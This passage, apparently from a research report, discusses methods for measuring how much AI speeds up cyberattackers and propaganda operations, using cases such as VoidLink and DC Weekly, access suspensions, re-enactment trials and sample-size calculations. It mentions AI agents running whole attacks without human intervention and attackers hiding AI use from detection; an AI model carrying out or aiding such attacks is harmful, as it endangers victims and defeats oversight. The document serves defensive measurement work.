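| Hours of human work | Nobody in full; police may recover some of it from seized computers | Evidence stays sealed until a trial |
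| Reused code | Security companies with large malware collections | The collections are a product they sell |
| The same attacker's earlier projects | Security companies and intelligence agencies | Secrecy, and doubt about who did what |
| Failed attempts | Targets and AI companies | Many targets never notice, and few have to report a failure |
| Final outcome | Victims, insurers and police | Embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits |

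The start date should be supported by more than a date in the attacker's own files, which is most of what Check Point had for VoidLink. The date the attacker adopted AI has to be established from evidence other than speed, or the study will be circular, as Unit 42's reasoning about FunkSec was.

Hours of human work are the hardest data to obtain. An AI company can see when someone sends a prompt, but not how long they spend testing the result or arguing with a partner. It may not even keep the prompts for long. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model, and this policy is a real disadvantage with customers. If Anthropic deleted everything after 30 days, records from the first two months of a three-month project would be gone by the time it ended, unless someone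 had flagged the account in time. Keeping data longer would help researchers, but it would also mean storing the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

AI companies could share much of this without publishing any prompts. For example, a company could report that an account's first request about a tool came 42 days before the first working version, that the user was active for about 60 hours, and which model answered. Those three facts would help other attackers very little, and together they would be more useful for estimating uplift than most of what companies publish now.

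### The same group before and after it adopts AI

The most direct design uses a group's own past as its baseline. Researchers choose a group with a long record, establish when it adopted AI, and compare its output before and after that date. They then look for anything else that changed around the same time.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) identified when DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet, began using AI. Its operators used the site to spread invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, and surrounded them with ordinary news to make the site look real. Until 20 September 2023, they copied that news almost word for word, mostly from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From that day the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere.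 One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The adoption date therefore doesn't depend on how much the site published.

The researchers downloaded the site's posts before the BBC exposed the operation in December 2023. The posts' automatic serial numbers showed that few were missing. The analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

DC Weekly's output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the ratio depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles a day, slows to 50, and then publishes 240 with AI. The uplift is 2.4 against the busy period and 4.8 against the slow one. Wack and colleagues used the busier period, which is the cautious choice. Economists have a similar problem when they evaluate job-training schemes, because people often enrol just after their earnings have fallen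 and some of the later recovery would have happened anyway. DC Weekly's operators may also have slowed because they were setting up the new system, in which case the lost output offsets some of the gain from adopting AI.

The 2.4 figure could still be too high. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, and any news site would probably have published more that month. Wack and colleagues adjust for coverage of Israel and Ukraine when they study the site's choice of topics, but the 2.4 figure compares daily output without that adjustment. They also say they can't rule out other changes inside the operation, such as new staff.

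AI also probably didn't make the writing faster, since pasting in someone else's article takes hardly any time. A better explanation is that AI gave the site more to publish. The operators could now use it to translate Russian state media, rewrite Fox News articles with the slant they wanted, and score articles to help choose among them. The 2.4 is therefore an uplift in volume, almost all of it filler, because the site planted only a dozen or so of its invented stories.

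In a survey of 880 Americans, the site's filler articles about Ukraine from after the switch were about as persuasive as earlier ones, and respondents found the site equally credible.

Hackers leave no public archive of their working times, but security companies have followed some groups, such as Midnight Blizzard, since before chatbots existed. The companies' files may hold the earlier working times needed for a before-and-after comparison.

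### Adopters and non-adopters

A before-and-after comparison credits AI with everything that changed in the meantime. Adding a group that did not adopt AI removes the changes that affected everyone. In this invented example, the figures are the days between new versions of a tool:

| Invented figures | Before | After | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that adopted AI | 12 days | 4 days | 3 |
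| Groups that did not | 12 days | 8 days | 1.5 |

The naive uplift is 3. But the other groups also sped up, by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because of better ordinary tools, so the uplift from AI is 3 / 1.5, or 2.

This assumes that the adopters would have sped up by the same factor as the others without AI. Assuming instead that they would have saved the same number of days can change the answer. If the adopters had gone from 6 days to 2, the ratios would still give an uplift of 2. But the adopters and the other groups would each have saved 4 days, so subtraction would show no effect from AI. Ratios are usually more sensible for speeds, though only a long record from before AI can show which assumption fits.

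Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, had such a record for engineers at Microsoft. They used 461 days of earlier data, with colleagues who never used either of two coding agents as a comparison, to predict how many code changes early adopters would have completed without the agents. The adopters completed 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier and found no gap, as expected if the two groups had been following the same trend. These engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is the agents' effect on top of those tools.

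Microsoft could see who used the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that researchers who rely on public traces can't distinguish someone who doesn't use AI from someone who hides it. Attackers have good reason to hide it. If half of the "non-adopters" in the example secretly used AI and went from 12 days to 4, the typical interval in that group would be 5.7 days (the geometric mean of 8 and 4), and the estimated uplift would fall from 2 to 1.4.

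People who choose to adopt AI also differ from those who don't. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers who had taken up coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not. Anthropic then gave 400 non-adopters access at random. Over the next six months, those with access began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not put out more papers. Some of the control group also used AI (25% used it for cleaning data, against 34% of those with access), so the trial probably understates the effect of using AI at all. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the adopters' higher output came from differences between the people rather than from their use of AI.

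The same is probably true of criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground forums and other sources, finds that up to the end of 2025 AI coding help mostly went to people who were already skilled, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. The comparison in the table accounts for adopters being faster from the start, but not for them improving faster, as ambitious and skilled people often do.

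### Sudden loss of access

If attackers lose access to AI for a reason unrelated to their own work, researchers can check whether they slow down, and whether they speed up again when access returns. Any other cause of both changes would have to start and end on the same dates.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the interruption to follow 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 for code they posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compare them with 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8 throughout.

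The share of proposed code changes that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable 5 users proposed about as many changes during the suspension (5.0 a day) as before the model's release (4.8) and after its return (5.2).

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. More than 90% of changes were already being merged, so a better model had little room to raise the share. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers themselves did 95% of the merging, so a merge shows only that the developer was satisfied. Hua also didn't measure working hours, so a developer who did the same work in half the time with Fable 5 would look the same as before. And people had used the model for only three days before it became unavailable, which is hardly long enough to change how they worked.

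The bigger problem for measuring uplift is that the developers switched models. During the suspension, about three-quarters of the treated group's changes in the data named Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 makes someone 3 times as fast as working without AI, and Opus 4.8 makes them 2.5 times as fast, losing Fable 5 reduces their speed only by a factor of 1.2. A study of the withdrawal would measure this difference between the models rather than the threefold uplift over working without AI. It would probably find an even smaller effect among attackers, because almost none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos.

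An earlier loss of access had the same weakness. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023 after the government banned it over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers released less software in the first two business days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found no significant overall effect on output, but noted that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was still available. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, also studied the period after the ban ended, comparing Italian developers with those in France and Portugal.

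Account bans are more common than withdrawals, but less useful for measuring uplift. AI companies ban people because of what they are doing, often when they are most active, so their activity would tend to fall even without a ban. Banned attackers may also reduce their activity for fear of exposure, or open another account. The AI company can no longer observe them after the ban, so only a security company already tracking the group could measure any change.

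An outage that took down several major AI services at once would be a better test, because its timing would be unrelated to attackers' activity. Security companies could check whether intrusions already under way paused during it. This would measure how much attackers relied on AI at the time, which may overstate the uplift. People who have worked with an agent for a year may be slower without it than if they had never had one.

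### Re-enacting the work with and without AI

When investigators recover a project's specification, as they did with VoidLink, researchers can have other people build a harmless version. Check Point's re-enactment had no group working without AI. A fuller study would go like this:

1. Security experts replace each harmful function in the specification with a harmless one of similar difficulty. A control panel for infected computers, for example, could manage the researchers' own test machines instead.
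2. The researchers recruit programming teams, match them in pairs by skill, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets AI.
3. Both teams get the same starting code, public tools and web access. The AI team uses the model the attacker used, or the closest one still available.
4. Testers who don't know which team had AI decide when each program meets the same requirements.
5. The researchers divide the time without AI by the time with it for each pair, and average the ratios. They report teams that never finish as well.

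*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the group without AI may use it anyway, and that the AI company may update the model halfway through. Either could spoil such a study, so researchers would have to monitor that group for AI use and use the same model version throughout.

The nearest existing trial, by Aguirre and colleagues, used set challenges with an eight-hour limit, whereas a re-enactment would be based on something an attacker actually built. A re-enactment would also cost far more, because ten teams of three working without AI for 20 weeks, the shorter of VoidLink's two schedules, would need 600 person-weeks of paid work. Newer models would be released before the teams finished. A more feasible study would have teams build one component that takes a week or two, though AI may help less with fitting components together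 than with writing them.

VoidLink's specification could favour AI-assisted development, because an AI wrote it for an AI agent to follow and a human team might have planned the work quite differently. The result would also depend on whom the researchers hire, since nobody is sure how skilled VoidLink's developer was. Testing both beginners and experienced programmers would at least show how much skill matters. Despite these limits, this is the best of the four designs for checking a claim about development speed, because it is the only one in which researchers can set the baseline conditions themselves. It can't show whether faster development leads to more victims.

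### How many incidents a study would need

Projects differ in length for many reasons, so a few cases prove little. Suppose researchers compare the development times of incidents with AI and incidents without it. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln r)²

Here r is the speed ratio to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the times. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of projects take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one. For a doubling of speed, r is 2 and ln r is 0.693, so n is 15.68 / 0.48, or about 33 incidents in each group.

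Detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up would take 96 incidents in each group. With 33 in each group, the estimate would be rough, because a measured ratio of 2 would have a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.2. Among the incidents in the earlier sections, only VoidLink has anything close to a documented start date for its development, and Talos's findings cast doubt on that date.

Several incidents by one group also provide less information than the same number by different groups, because they resemble each other. In Hua's data, the correlation between the outcomes of changes by the same developer was 0.42. If attacks by the same group were as strongly correlated and each group contributed three, the number needed would rise from 33 to about 61.

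Pairing similar projects reduces the number of incidents needed. If the logarithms of the times have a correlation of 0.75 within each pair, about nine pairs are enough to detect a doubling in speed. The pairs could be matched teams in a re-enactment, or two projects by each of nine criminal groups, one from before AI and one from after. Finding nine groups with good records seems achievable, but finding 66 unrelated incidents with reliable start dates does not.

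A larger sample does not reduce bias. Suppose AI makes no difference to speed, but the way cases become public makes those involving AI look twice as fast. A study with 1,000 incidents in each group would then find a ratio of about 2, with an interval from 1.8 to 2.2, which excludes the true ratio of 1.

### What a shared database would need

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security companies build a "widely accessible database" linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. The idea is sound because the two hold different information. A security company that finds new malware could send its fingerprint to AI companies, which could search their logs for the same code and report when work on it began. The security company would already know about earlier projects by the group behind the malware, and perhaps about its victims.

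A database that covers only AI misuse would have no baseline. It would also need attacks in which investigators had looked for AI and found none, along with failed attempts. If access were wide, attackers could learn which traces gave them away. Releasing a public version with dates and durations, and a restricted one with the technical evidence, would remove most of this risk.

Existing databases serve other purposes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. Its entry *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* records the industry, who was affected, the types of harm and the task the AI performed ("content generation"). These fields help count incidents by type, but the entry omits when the work began, which model was used, how many hours people worked, and any reused code or earlier projects.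 It describes the outcome only in general terms.

The entry's explanation, which an AI wrote from a news article, also calls AI "a pivotal factor" in the break-ins. That is a claim about uplift, but the entry contains no estimate of what the attacker would have achieved without AI. A researcher who counted such entries as cases where AI made the difference would be assuming the uplift they were trying to measure.

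Anthropic could fit everything it observed in the banned accounts into the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue's categories, but it found no codes for the behaviour that determines an operation's speed and scale, such as an AI running a whole attack without human intervention. Companies that pooled their records using ATT&CK alone would lose that information.

A smaller step would help more than adding entries to any of these. AI companies could complete the minimum record for a random sample of the accounts they ban for cyberattacks, say 100 a year, and publish the results even when the attacker achieved nothing. The sample would still leave out people the companies never catch, but it would not favor striking cases.
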